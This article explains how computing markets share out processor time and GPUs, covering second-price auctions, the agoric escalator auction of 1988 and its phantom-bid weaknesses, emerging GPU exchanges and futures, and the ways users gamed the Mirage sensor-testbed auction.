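# Security failures of market mechanisms used to coordinate AI agents and compute

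## Markets for sharing out computing work

A computing market is a market mechanism for processor time, storage or services that run on computers. A market mechanism is a set of rules that turns bids or offers into an allocation and payments. The bidders may be people or programs, including AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as buying, bidding or calling tools. Today these agents are usually built on a language model. Computer scientists have proposed computing markets since the 1960s and built some of them, but few reached everyday use.

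### Why a shared computer needs a rule

A computing system needs an allocation policy when it cannot run every job. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, describes this problem on PlanetLab, a worldwide pool of research machines where the load reached many times the capacity. No committee could rank jobs at that scale, and the institutions that supplied the machines had little reason to add more. The system therefore needed a rule for deciding which users would go without.

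The simplest way to share a machine is a queue, but a queue ignores what each job is worth, so a researcher with a deadline tomorrow may wait behind someone whose job isn't urgent. Fixed shares have a similar flaw. Lai's *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* gives the example of Alice, who has a weight of 2 and so gets two thirds of the machine, and Bob, who has a weight of 1 and gets the rest. This works only while Alice's work matters more. When Bob has a client waiting and Alice's programs are only tidying up memory, Alice still gets two thirds, and she gains nothing by yielding. If users set their own weights, everybody asks for the maximum. If an administrator adjusts the weights by hand, the changes will be slow and often wrong.

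Lai's remedy is to give Alice and Bob an income in credits, with Alice getting twice as much as Bob, and let them bid for the machine. Each user's share equals their bid divided by the sum of all bids. Alice has a reason to bid low for housekeeping and save her credits for more important work, and over the long run she can still do twice as much as Bob.

To test the idea, Lai simulated ten users of one processor, whose tasks were worth nothing if they missed their deadlines. Obedient users, who gave each task a weight equal to its true value, kept the total benefit high even under heavy load. Users who claimed the top weight for everything did well while the machine was lightly loaded, but once the load saturated it, the benefit fell to zero because the processor spent its time on tasks that missed their deadlines. Self-interested users with credits to budget did as well as the obedient ones.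 The simulation is good evidence against letting users choose weights without a budget. It is weaker evidence for Lai's further claim that the market forces users to reveal their true values, since the simulated bidders all followed one budgeting formula and never tried to cheat the market.

A fixed price would also make users think before requesting machines. But when demand is low, a fixed price leaves machines idle, and when demand is high, several buyers will pay it and the seller cannot tell which of them needs the machine most. A price that moves with demand avoids both problems but makes more work for users, many of whom would rather queue. Shneidman and colleagues point out that bidders must forecast what a job will consume and then put a price on, for example, four hours of processor time a week before a conference deadline.

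### One job, from bid to payment

Suppose a cloud provider is auctioning one overnight slot on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), from ten in the evening until six. Three companies want the slot, and each has an agent bidding for it. The slot is worth $100 to Arden, $80 to Birch and $50 to Cole, meaning that each would only break even at that price. Each agent sends a sealed bid before nine. At nine the auctioneer clears the market, which means deciding which bid wins and at what price. The auctioneer then charges the winner and gives its job access to the machines.

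In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If all three bid honestly, Arden wins but gains nothing, because it pays $100 for something worth $100. Arden's agent should therefore bid below its value, but how far below depends on Birch's bid, which it cannot see. A bid of $81 would win the slot at a profit, but a bid of $75 would lose it to Birch, and the GPUs would run an $80 job overnight while a $100 job waited.

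In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Arden bids $100, Birch bids $80 and Cole bids $50, Arden wins, pays $80 and gains $20. The table shows what happens to Arden under each rule when Birch and Cole make these bids.

| Arden's bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | wins, pays $120, loses $20 | wins, pays $80, gains $20 |
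| $100 (honest) | wins, pays $100, gains nothing | wins, pays $80, gains $20 |
| $81 | wins, pays $81, gains $19 | wins, pays $80, gains $20 |
| $75 | Birch wins; Arden gains nothing | Birch wins; Arden gains nothing |

In the second-price column, Arden never gains by lying, and this holds whatever the numbers are. Let *v* be what the slot is worth to a bidder and *p* the highest rival bid. The bidder gets *v* − *p* if it wins and zero if it loses, and it cannot change *p*. It therefore wants to win when *p* is below *v* and lose when *p* is above *v*, and a bid of *v* does both. Bidding less than *v* changes the outcome only when *p* falls between the bid and *v*, in which case the bidder misses a profit. Bidding more changes the outcome only when *p* falls between *v* and the bid, in which case the bidder buys at a loss. For example, if Birch had bid $110, it would have paid $100 for a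 slot worth $80 to it.

Economists call a mechanism strategyproof when no single participant can gain by misstating what it wants or what that is worth to it. This saves effort as well as money, because Arden's agent doesn't have to predict what Birch will do. But the proof assumes that the eight GPUs exist, that each bidder uses one identity and acts alone, and that the auctioneer truthfully reports the second-highest bid.

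Real jobs seldom fit a single slot. In a combinatorial auction, a bidder can make one bid for a bundle, such as 32 machines for 8 hours, and the auctioneer looks for the set of compatible bids with the highest total. If one bidder offers $100 for two machines together and two others offer $60 and $55 for one each, the two smaller bids win because they total $115. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) gives a more realistic example, in which a buyer would like Nvidia's B200 chips but would accept more hours on the older H100 for a little less money.

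In a double auction, sellers compete too. Suppose Arden, Birch and Cole bid $100, $80 and $50 for one slot each, and three providers ask $40, $60 and $90. Two slots can trade at any price between $60 and $80, and the auction's rule picks the midpoint, $70. If Birch bids $65 instead, it still gets a slot, but the price falls to $62.50. Birch saves $7.50 by understating the most it would pay, so this double auction is not strategyproof.

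### From Sutherland's auction to GPU futures

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer at Harvard, in one of several papers from that period on pricing computer time. Interest soon faded, according to Shneidman and colleagues, because the schemes were complicated for what they delivered and most shared machines had a single owner and cooperative users. In 1988 Miller and Drexler proposed agoric systems, software systems in which programs own resources and trade them at prices, and *Incentive Engineering* recast processor scheduling as an auction. Spawn, a "distributed computational economy", followed in 1992. Nisan (1998) reported on POPCORN, an online market for computation with both single-sided and double auctions. Yet in 2005 Lai knew of no market-based allocator that anyone could buy or download. Researchers were by then trying auctions on shared testbeds,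 and *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues) describes the design of two, including Mirage, and the experience with them. In 2009 Amazon began letting ordinary cloud customers bid for unused capacity through its Spot Instances, and it later replaced the bidding with prices that follow longer-term supply and demand.

Most AI computing power, or compute, is still sold through private negotiation. Salmon describes an AI company executive calling Amazon or the GPU cloud company CoreWeave to ask for a price. The consultancy BCG reports that buyers commit to roughly 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. Price swings give them some reason to commit early. By BCG's figures, the hourly rent of an H100 GPU fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 by April 2026.

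Several firms want to replace trading by telephone with exchanges. SF Compute runs a marketplace for GPU clusters in which buyers can resell what they do not use. OneChronos, which runs an electronic venue for trading shares, joined in 2025 with Auctionomics, the company of the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, to design a combinatorial auction for GPU time. After Upstarts Media published *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, a rival called Compute Exchange told the outlet that it had already held a GPU auction that year. OneChronos was still seeking approval for its marketplace in August 2026, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026).

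Futures, contracts that set a price today for something to be delivered or settled later, have met more resistance. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch two on 5 October 2026, each covering a month's rent of an H100 or a B200. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, then extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, saying the product raised novel or complex issues (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). CME's Terrence Duffy had already complained about the delay because the prediction-market exchange Kalshi was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In mid-November the exchanges Nodal and Architect were still seeking permission for their own futures (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute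 futures*).

### What an AI agent can buy

An agent with an access key and a funded account can already spend money on computing. It mainly buys the use of language models, which providers bill by the token, a unit of text. BCG dates the end of flat fees for large customers to the spring of 2026, when in April Anthropic began moving enterprise customers to $20 a seat plus a charge per token, and OpenAI began charging for its coding tool Codex by the token. Every step an agent takes now adds to somebody's bill. An agent can also rent cloud machines through the same programming interface that engineers use, and call outside tools, such as search or data services, that charge by the request. In nearly all of these transactions, the seller posts a price and the agent accepts or declines it.

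Bidding for computing work is still mostly a plan. BCG expects token prices to move with demand, as wholesale electricity prices do, but presents this as the likely next step. Salmon describes agents that turn a goal in plain English into a detailed bid for an exchange to execute, and argues that compute markets became possible only with such agents. This is an overstatement, because designers had languages for bidding on bundles two decades earlier. They lacked users willing to fill in the bids, and Shneidman and colleagues thought the bidding interface was a greater obstacle than the auction theory. An agent could remove that obstacle, but its owner would then depend on the agent's estimate of what a job is worth.

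Tasks are the third thing traded, and in these markets agents are the sellers. The idea goes back at least to Enterprise, a 1988 scheduler in which idle machines bid for work. Task auctions for agents built on language models are still mostly proposals and experiments.

### How a market fails without a break-in

In these markets, a security failure is an outcome in which self-interested conduct, fraud or the market's own dynamics defeats the purpose the market was built for. Identifying a failure therefore requires knowing that purpose. Shneidman and colleagues list several that a shared system might have: giving machines to the users who value them most, raising revenue, and favouring small experiments or under-represented groups. A high price on a busy night does not by itself defeat any of these purposes, and may mean the market is working as intended.

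Manipulation means using moves that the rules permit to shift the price or the allocation in one's own favour, as Lai's users did when they claimed top priority for every task. Fraud means lying about a fact that others rely on. The provider in the overnight auction might deliver six GPUs and bill for eight, or invent a rival bid of $99 so that Arden pays $99 instead of $80. In collusion, competitors jointly get better prices than competition would give them, with or without an agreement. If Arden pays Birch $10 to stay away, Arden wins at Cole's $50 and saves $20 after the bribe, while the provider receives $30 less. Instability can arise without any wrongdoing. For example, a thousand agents see that computing is cheap at three in the morning, all move their jobs to that hour, drive up the price, and all move back.

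These kinds overlap in some cases. For example, opening a second account under another name is fraud if the market's rules forbid it and manipulation if they don't.

None of this requires anyone to steal a password or exploit a bug. When Birch stays away, every message the auctioneer receives is genuine and the software computes the $50 price correctly. Ordinary computer security controls who may send a bid and detects whether someone has altered it on the way, but it cannot check whether the bid is sincere.

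According to the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), compute prices are set mainly in opaque private deals, and dominant firms may have significant power over them. Compute futures would mostly settle in cash against a published index of rental prices, and some of these indexes use rates that providers post. The CFTC therefore asks what would stop a provider from moving such an index by changing its posted rate, steering capacity towards or away from a venue whose trades count in the index, or declining to trade while prices are being sampled for the index, all of which a provider can do on its own.

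## The agoric design of 1988 and the abuses it foresaw

Agoric systems take their name from the *agora*, the Greek meeting place and market. Miller and Drexler (1988) set out the general design in *Markets and Computation*, and Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out how such a system would sell processor time and storage in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*. Thomas Malone, who designed Enterprise, had argued that programmers could build computer markets whose participants never behave opportunistically. Miller and Drexler replied that this would work only inside something like a single firm. In an open system, people with opposing interests write the programs, and competition may also favour selfish programs even if nobody designed them to be selfish.

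### Programs that own, charge and delegate

The traders are "objects", pieces of software ranging from a small routine to a large database, that interact only by sending messages. Machine owners charge objects for memory and processor time. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, until the bill reaches the person who wanted the work done. If that person also owns the machine, the money returns to them, but the prices still show which resources are scarce.

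Objects pay for services through expense accounts. The client, the object requesting a service, sends access to its account with the request, and the consultant, the object providing the service, draws on that account while it works. A consultant may charge whatever it likes, so a client takes a risk if it gives access to its whole account. It can instead open a new account with a limited sum, but if the sum is too small, the job will be cut off partway through.

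A small program cannot bargain well against "sophisticated, potentially malicious objects", so *Markets and Computation* has it delegate the bargaining to business agents. Many objects share these programs, which specialise in buying, selling and managing resources. A program that needs a lookup table, for example, asks an agent that has information about the available kinds, and the agent can switch to a more compact kind when memory becomes expensive.

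But the program must first choose an agent, and if it uses another agent to make that choice, it must choose that one too. The paper's solution is to give each object a fixed agent-selecting agent when it is created and let competition eliminate the objects with bad ones. That may improve the population over time, but it doesn't help the owner of an object that has gone broke.

### The escalator auction

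In an auction for processor time, a program can raise its bid only while it is running. If it bids 5 credits for a slice of time and the price stays at 6, it never runs, so it can't detect that its bid is too low. *Incentive Engineering* compares this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". The solution is a bid that rises automatically while the program waits to run.

A process, meaning a running program, enters the auction by giving the auction house its suspended state, an initial bid and access to an expense account. It also chooses an escalator for its bid. One escalator is stationary, and each of the others raises all the bids on it at a fixed rate. The house caps the initial bid and immediately withdraws the cost of handling it from the account. At the start of each time slice, the house compares the top bids on all the escalators, runs the highest bidder and charges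 it the second-highest bid. If the highest bidder's account cannot cover its bid, the house removes the bid without running the process and enters a new bid for the account's balance on the stationary escalator.

In the example below, A's bid starts at 0 on an escalator that rises by 3 credits per slice, and B's starts at 4 on one that rises by 1. C and D make fixed bids of 5, but D arrives two slices after the others.

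| Slice | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | | C runs and pays 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | | | B runs and pays 3 |
| 3 | 6 | | | 5 | A runs and pays 5 |

A ran before a newer process that had entered with a higher bid, even though A was asleep the whole time. Without the cap on initial bids, new processes could keep entering above A when the processor is crowded. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the cap, no new process can enter above it, and only a finite number of older bids can be ahead. Every process that uses the fastest escalator will therefore run eventually, provided its account can pay.

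The rate of escalation also determines how often a process runs. Suppose a slice costs a steady 120 credits and a process bids on an escalator that rises by 3 credits per slice, with its bid returning to zero after each run. The bid takes 40 slices to reach the price, so the process gets one slice in 40. With an escalator that rises by 6, it would get one slice in 20. In general, a repeat bidder gets a share of about *R*/*P*, where *R* is the rise per slice and *P* is the price.

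Either way, the process spends an average of *R* credits per slice, because it pays *P* for a fraction *R*/*P* of the slices. If the price doubles, the process runs half as often and spends the same amount. The rate of escalation is therefore a budget. When many processes bid this way, the price settles at the sum of their rates, and each process gets a share of the slices equal to its own rate divided by that sum. Lai later applied the same rule to bids.

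*Markets and Computation* points out that under the older method of giving every process an equal turn, a program can take time from the others by starting more copies of itself. The escalators remove this abuse because the program's owner pays for the share each copy gets.

When prices fluctuate, a slowly rising bid is unlikely to meet the price at the top of a sharp peak and more likely to meet it on the way down, so slow escalators cost less per slice than fast ones.

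### A losing bid that raises the price

*Incentive Engineering* set the security goal that no process in its auction should be able to force a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself. The auction does not meet this goal, because the second-highest bid sets the winner's price.

Suppose three processes have fixed bids of 12, 5 and 4 credits, and no others arrive. The first runs and pays 5, and then the second runs and pays 4. If the second had bid 11, it would still have run second and paid 4, but the first would have paid 11. This attack carries some risk because the bids are sealed and the attacker has to guess its rival's. If it bids 13, it runs first and pays 12. If it bids 11 and a newcomer bids 10, it pays 10 for its slice instead of 4. But the rival's bid is easy to predict if the rival always re-enters at zero on the same escalator.

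Advertisers have exploited the same weakness. Search engines sell a ranked list of advertising positions, and each advertiser pays the bid of the one below. Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, give an example in which two advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, $1.00 for the first and $0.50 for the second. The next bid down is $0.10, so the second advertiser pays $0.10. If the second advertiser raises its bid to $0.99, it still pays $0.10, but the first advertiser's profit falls from 50 cents a click to 1 cent. The first advertiser can retaliate by lowering its bid to $0.98, which leaves its rival in the top position paying $0.98 for a click worth $0.50. They keep undercutting each other until their bids reach $0.56 and $0.55. On the escalators, the runner-up gets the next slice instead of the next position, but a sleeping process cannot retaliate by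 lowering its bid unless an agent does so for it.

The motive is commercial, since a company that exhausts a rival's advertising budget faces less competition afterwards. To see how common the practice was, Zhou and Lukose looked at the top seven bids for each of 55 keywords related to "inkjet" and found that about 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart. This suggests the practice was common, but a one-cent gap can also come from a higher bidder trying to stay just ahead, and the data do not show who moved last. The bidding software GoToast offered a rule called Gap Jammer, which Zhou and Lukose identify as vindictive bidding, and this is better evidence of intent.

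In the escalator auction, an attacker may not need the money it bids. The house collects only the handling cost when a process places a bid, and it checks whether the account can cover the bid only when that bid is the highest. Suppose an attacker bids 11 credits from an account that holds only the handling cost, and another process wins with a bid of 12. The winner pays 11, the amount of the second-highest bid. In the next slice the attacker's bid is the highest, the house finds that the account cannot cover it, and the bid drops to the stationary escalator at zero. By then it has set the price for one slice, or for several if a higher bid arrived in time for each of them. The attacker can then pay another handling fee and repeat the attack.

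Checking the runner-up's account as well would stop an empty account from setting the price. But the rules don't set money aside for bids, so an account holding 11 credits could back twenty bids of 11, and each would pass the check. To prevent this, the house would have to reserve the full amount of every bid and add to the reserve as the bid rose. Even then, a rival with real money could use the first attack.

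The seller can also place the losing bid, as became clear when Ethereum developers revived the escalator in 2020. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger whose users pay fees to have their transactions recorded. Dan Finlay proposed in *Another simple Gas fee model* that users specify a starting fee, an increase for each block of transactions, and a maximum. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) presented the idea on its blog as a counter-proposal to EIP-1559, another proposed reform of the fee market.

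Hasu and Georgios Konstantopoulos, writing for Deribit Insights, corrected a claim on the same blog that users would pay only the second price. Under the actual proposal, users paid their own bids. They argued that a second-price rule would fail unless the system destroyed the fees, because miners, who chose the transactions, would fill blocks with their own bids to push up the price. They also objected that an escalating bid reveals to the whole network how much a user is willing to pay. In the 1988 design, only the auction house would learn this, though it acts as the seller's agent.

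### Rent, retainers and free riders

In the agoric design, a landlord rents storage to the highest bidders, and the highest bid that does not fit sets the rent for all tenants in the next period. A losing bid can do more damage here than in the processor auction. Suppose the memory is full, every tenant would stay at any rent below 10 credits, and the best waiting bid is 4. A newcomer that bids 9 gets no space, but it raises every tenant's rent from 4 to 9 and pays only a handling deposit. Its main risk is that a tenant leaves anyway and it has to rent the space.

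Objects that cannot pay rent lose their storage. This serves as garbage collection, which finds and deletes data no program still needs. Ordinary garbage collection has trouble with a ring of useless objects that refer to one another across several companies' machines. One way to detect the ring is to move all of it onto one machine, but that means sending private data to companies the owner may not trust. Under a rent system, no data has to move. The ring has no outside income, so it runs out of money and each landlord evicts its part.

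Some objects are valuable but rarely used. The paper's example is a plan for dealing with the next asteroid impact. Such an object pays its rent by charging its clients a retainer, a fee for remaining available. But each client would rather let the others pay, and a client that pays while its competitor does not has higher costs.

Dividing the retainer equally does not solve the problem. Drexler and Miller give the example of a $30 rent shared by three clients, who each pay $10. If two of them send their requests through a middleman, the consultant sees only two clients and charges each $15. The two behind the middleman then pay $7.50 each, and the third pays $15. This is the reverse of a false-name bid, in which one participant pretends to be several.

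Their answer is the dividend algorithm, which turns the retainer into an investment. The consultant asks each client how many times it expects to use the service and divides the retainer in proportion to these estimates. Each later use carries a surcharge, which the consultant distributes among the clients in proportion to what they paid in. If the retainer is *F* and a client reports *N* expected uses out of a total of *T* across all clients, it pays *F* × *N*/*T* now and receives *F* × *N*/*T*² whenever anyone uses the service.

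The table shows the cost for a client that will use the service five times. The retainer is 10 credits, and the other clients will use the service a total of five times and report this accurately.

| Uses reported | Retainer paid | Surcharges paid to others | Dividends from others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 (honest) | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
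| 20 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 6.80 |

Clients pay the least when they report honestly. When everyone does, each client pays in proportion to its real use, so hiding behind a middleman no longer saves money.

The algorithm is not strategyproof, because a client is only sure to do best by reporting honestly if the other clients' reports add up to the right total. If the others report ten uses but make only five, the client in the table does best by reporting about 3.3. This saves it very little, since it pays 4.38 credits instead of 4.44, and Drexler and Miller thought a client would rarely know enough about the others to tell whether to overstate or understate its own use. That is reasonable for clients acting separately, but clients that share their plans would know more.

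Another flaw in the simplest form of the algorithm is that the dividend accounts keep growing, and the surcharge grows with them. The paper therefore proposes shrinking the accounts over time at a chosen rate, which also means clients need to forecast only their near-term use.

### Access, identity and reputation

All these rules depend on programs being unable to read each other's memory or spend each other's money. Encapsulation prevents one object from examining or altering another's contents. Without it, a competitor could copy valuable code or rewrite a bidding agent's instructions. The agoric design extends the same protection to resources, so an object keeps its memory and processor time until it gives them up or its lease runs out.

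Capability security controls which objects can communicate. An object can get access to another only by creating it, by receiving access from its own creator, or by receiving access in a message from an object that already has it. A program therefore cannot reach a bank account by guessing the account's name. *Markets and Computation* adds that this protection has to come from the programming language or the operating system underneath. If a secure language runs on top of an insecure one, programs written in the insecure language can ignore the rules.

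A phantom bid breaks none of these rules, because the bidder has proper access to the auction house and offers an account it owns. A consultant that accepts a client's money and does poor work also breaks none of them. The design relies on reputation to deal with dishonest sellers.

A negative reputation system warns buyers away from sellers that have behaved badly. It fails when new identities are cheap, because a seller that gains 50 credits by cheating can spend 1 credit on a new name with a clean record. A positive system directs buyers to sellers that have earned their trust. Because a new name has no value in such a system, a cheat that changes its name loses all the business its old one attracted. According to *Markets and Computation*, a positive system requires only that no seller can use another's identity. But if praise from customers is enough to earn a good reputation, that requirement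 is insufficient, because a seller can invent the customers.

The paper does describe a more reliable source of praise. A rating service buys from sellers as an ordinary customer, like an anonymous restaurant critic, and sells its findings. Sellers cannot tell which customer is the rating service, so they have a reason to treat every customer well. New sellers, who have no record, can put down a cash bond that they lose if they perform badly. Both sides must then trust someone to hold the bond and judge the work. Payments also require a trusted party, since the authors knew of no secure way for machines that distrust each other to exchange currency without a third machine acting as a bank.

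### Problems the authors left open

*Incentive Engineering* describes ways its own mechanisms could be abused. A consultant that runs the dividend algorithm has a direct incentive to embezzle money or misreport its earnings. The method for forecasting storage costs rewards objects that quote low to attract clients and charge more once switching has become expensive. The paper's first remedy is for objects to use standard, trusted programs for these tasks, which can recognise one another by unforgeable identities. This protects a program only when it deals with others of the same kind.

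The rescue procedure for objects about to lose their storage is also unreliable. An object that cannot pay its rent alerts its clients, which pass the alert on to their own clients until one of them has the money. This works only if the messages travel faster than the eviction, and the design has no rule for when they would. Code for the procedure was published but had never been run. Another unsolved problem was how objects should revise their forecasts of future use when clever, self-interested participants supplied some of the information.

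The 1988 design leaves open how high to cap initial bids in the escalator auction, how many escalators to run and at what speeds, and how to charge for storing the record of a bid. The storage charge affects the phantom bid, whose owner otherwise pays only for handling. If the house charged by how long a bid waits, patient processes on slow escalators would pay the most, and a phantom bid that lasts for one slice would cost almost nothing extra.

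## How users gamed the auctions and quotas of real computers

The abuses in the agoric design were hypothetical, but Mirage, an auction for equipment at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley, had real users, and its designers recorded their bids. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes four ways users gamed the auction in the first four months.

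### An hourly auction for sensor nodes

Mirage allocated 148 wireless sensor nodes in the laboratory's ceiling, 97 MICA2 nodes and 51 MICA2DOT nodes. Researchers at universities and companies used these small computers to test software for sensor networks. Experiments could not share a node, so each user needed exclusive use of a block of nodes for some hours. Before a conference deadline, most users wanted all 97 MICA2 nodes at once.

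The auction opened on 9 December 2004. By 8 April 2005 it had received 322 bids and allocated 11 research projects a total of 312,148 node-hours, roughly 70% of what the testbed could supply. A node-hour is one node used for one hour.

Users bid by specifying a number of nodes, a length of up to 32 hours, a range of acceptable start times and a price in credits, a virtual currency that the system issued. For example, a user might offer 99 credits for any 64 nodes for 4 hours at some time in the next day. Winners paid what they had bid. The auction cleared every hour and sold time up to 72 hours ahead, so each hour another hour on every node went on sale.

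Finding the set of bids with the highest total can take far too long when bids are for bundles, so Mirage used a greedy rule. The software divided each bid by the number of node-hours requested and sorted the bids by this rate. It then went down the list and accepted each bid that still fit in the grid.

Under this rule, a bid's total matters less than its rate. A bid of 800 credits for 80 nodes over 10 hours has a rate of 1 credit per node-hour. A bid of 20 credits for one node over 10 hours has a rate of 2 and goes first. That is harmless if both jobs fit, but if the large job needs every node, the small one shuts it out.

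The designers knew that Mirage was not strategyproof. Nobody had a strategyproof design for repeated auctions of bundles, and the designers wanted to see whether and how users would try to game the system.

### Low bids and late revisions

At first, Mirage showed every outstanding bid to everyone, to help users who had never had to price an experiment. Users bid low when they saw little demand, and one user often bid 1 or 2 credits when there were no other bids. Low bids do no harm when the nodes would otherwise be idle, but a seller who needed the revenue would want a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.

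Underbidding does harm when a rival arrives before the auction clears. Suppose one researcher would pay 100 credits for tonight's nodes and another would pay 60. The first sees no other bids, offers 2 credits and goes home. The second then offers 3 and wins, even though the first values the nodes more.

In theory, users can correct this by revising their bids until the one who values the nodes more outbids the other. But most Mirage users bid once and logged out, and only a few stayed online long enough to narrowly outbid the others at the last minute, according to Ng's *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (2011). The auction therefore sometimes cleared on bids that understated what the nodes were worth.

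Software that raises bids automatically works well when one item is for sale. In Mirage, whether a higher bid would win depended on how all the other bundles fitted together, so Ng and colleagues thought such software would have to repeat the auction's clearing calculation.

### Shorter requests that jumped the queue

The 72-hour grid caused more serious trouble. Before the deadline for SenSys, a conference on sensor networks, users had booked the whole grid, so the only free time was the one-hour column added each hour. A 32-hour request had to wait for 32 new columns, but a 16-hour request could win after 16, and the longer request then had to start waiting again. The shorter request won no matter how much the longer one offered, because the software never compared their prices at a time when both could fit.

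AuYoung and colleagues give the example of one user who needs four hours and another who needs two. After two hours the second user takes both new columns. If that user keeps asking for two hours at a time, the first may never get a turn.

Users noticed this and shortened their requests, and their rivals responded by shortening theirs further. At the height of demand, no request for more than two hours could succeed. A user with a longer experiment could bid for it in pieces, but risked paying for some pieces and losing the rest, a risk that bidding for bundles is meant to remove.

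On 29 March 2005 the designers hid outstanding bids, which greatly reduced the underbidding and the revisions, but they kept publishing past winning bids as a guide to prices. They also extended the grid to 104 hours while requiring every job to start within the first 72.

The longer grid removed the advantage of short requests. No job could start in the last 32 columns, so if a node was free at the latest permitted start time, it was also free for the 32 hours from then. A 32-hour request could now compete with a 2-hour request for the same opening, and the one with the higher rate went first. But when the grid was full, short jobs had the same wait as long ones.

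The fix addressed the duration of a request but not the number of nodes it asked for. A bid for 97 nodes still needed all of them at the same time, so a bid for fewer nodes could still block it.

### The auction sandwich

Four days later, on 2 April, the following bids arrived for the 97 MICA2 nodes. Ng and colleagues call the attack an auction sandwich.

| Time | User | Bid in credits | Nodes | Hours | Credits per node-hour |
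|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:58 | U2 | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 0.512 |
| 05:05 | U1 | 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.052 |
| 05:28 | U1 | 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.813 |
| 06:12 | U1 | 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.008 |

The 2005 paper misprints U2's rate as 0.0512. The correct figure is 1,590 ÷ (97 × 32) = 0.512, as in Ng's thesis.

U1 wanted all 97 nodes for four hours and split the request into three bids. The bid of 130 credits for 40 nodes had the highest rate, so the software placed it first. That left 57 nodes free during those hours, too few for U2 and all the other bidders, who each wanted all 97. U1's other two bids took the 57 nodes for 6 credits.

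U1 paid 136 credits for 388 node-hours, or about 0.35 credits per node-hour. U2 lost despite offering 0.512. A single bid for the same nodes would have had to beat U2's rate on all 388 node-hours, which would have cost U1 about 199 credits.

U1 could have carried out the sandwich for far fewer credits. U2 needed every node, so a bid of 3 credits for one node for four hours, a rate of 0.75, would have shut U2 out. A bid of 1 credit could then have taken the other 96 nodes. U1 had good reason to spend more, though, because other users' bids were now hidden and U1 could only guess at the rate to beat.

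Although the bids were now hidden, the list of past winners still showed that people asked for all 97 nodes before a deadline. From this, U1 knew that nobody would compete for the leftovers. The greedy rule had been vulnerable to the same attack since December, but the designers had not seen anyone use it.

### What the designers proposed next

One proposal was to replace the greedy rule with mixed-integer programming, which searches for the combination of bids with the highest total value. Given the bids of 2 April, the program would compare U2's 1,590 credits with U1's 136, or schedule one job after the other if U2 could wait. The search might not finish within the hour, so the designers planned to run both methods and use the better result.

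AuYoung and colleagues describe an improvement that takes less computation. The software runs the greedy rule ten times, with the leading bids in a different order each time, and keeps the best allocation. A run that started with U2's bid would have brought in far more than 136 credits, so Mirage was probably not using this version when the sandwich succeeded.

Ng and colleagues also considered limiting each user to one outstanding bid or to one allocation at a time. But Mirage's accounts belonged to projects, and a project's owner could add users without asking the administrator, so a colleague could have placed the second bid. A limit on each project would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a project from running two real experiments at once.

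Another possible rule was to consider a user's overlapping bids in order from the lowest rate to the highest. U1's 130-credit bid would then have waited behind the bids of 1 and 5 credits, and U2 would have come before all three. The designers suggested discouraging underbidding with a fee for each revision, which would give users a reason to bid seriously the first time.

None of these changes would have made honest bidding the best strategy. VCG payments charge each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. They would make honest bidding the best strategy within a single auction, but only if the software always finds the best allocation. The designers therefore looked at a faster scheme by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, which keeps the greedy rule but changes the payment. Each winner pays the rate of the first bidder it shut out, multiplied by the node-hours it won. The scheme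 is strategyproof if every user wants one particular set of nodes and hours and places a single bid for it.

The sandwich breaks that condition and is more profitable under this payment rule. U1's 40-node bid shuts out U2, so U1 pays 0.512 × 160, or about 82 credits, for that bid. U1 pays nothing for its other two bids because U2 has already lost and they shut out nobody else. With a single bid for all 97 nodes, U1 would pay about 199 credits. Splitting the request would therefore save U1 117 credits, compared with 63 under Mirage's rule.

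When auctions repeat, a user who would win today against strong competition may pay less by waiting until tomorrow, even if each day's auction is strategyproof on its own. One remedy is to keep tracking prices after a user wins and charge the lowest price they could have got within the time they were willing to wait.

Ng developed these ideas into Roller, which sells time in a rolling grid like the repaired one in Mirage. Roller gives users no reason to misstate the value or size of a job, and administrators can choose how strongly it discourages lies about timing. But Ng assumes that each user wants only one set of resources at a time, and a similar assumption limited the earlier scheme.

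### Whether the auction was worth having

Despite all this, Ng and colleagues concluded that an auction could serve users much better than equal shares or a queue. They pointed to heavy competition for nodes and to bids per node-hour that ranged over four orders of magnitude, a difference that would not affect the order of a queue.

The range of bids is weaker evidence than it looks, because gaming widened it. Users who bid 1 or 2 credits on quiet nights were responding to the lack of competition, whatever their experiments were worth. U1 bid three times for the same four hours and the same purpose, yet the highest rate was 107 times the lowest. The change in prices over time is more convincing, because they rose exponentially before the deadlines for SenSys and for SIGCOMM, a networking conference, as one would expect if the nodes had become more valuable to bidders. But users also tried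 hardest to manipulate the auction in those weeks.

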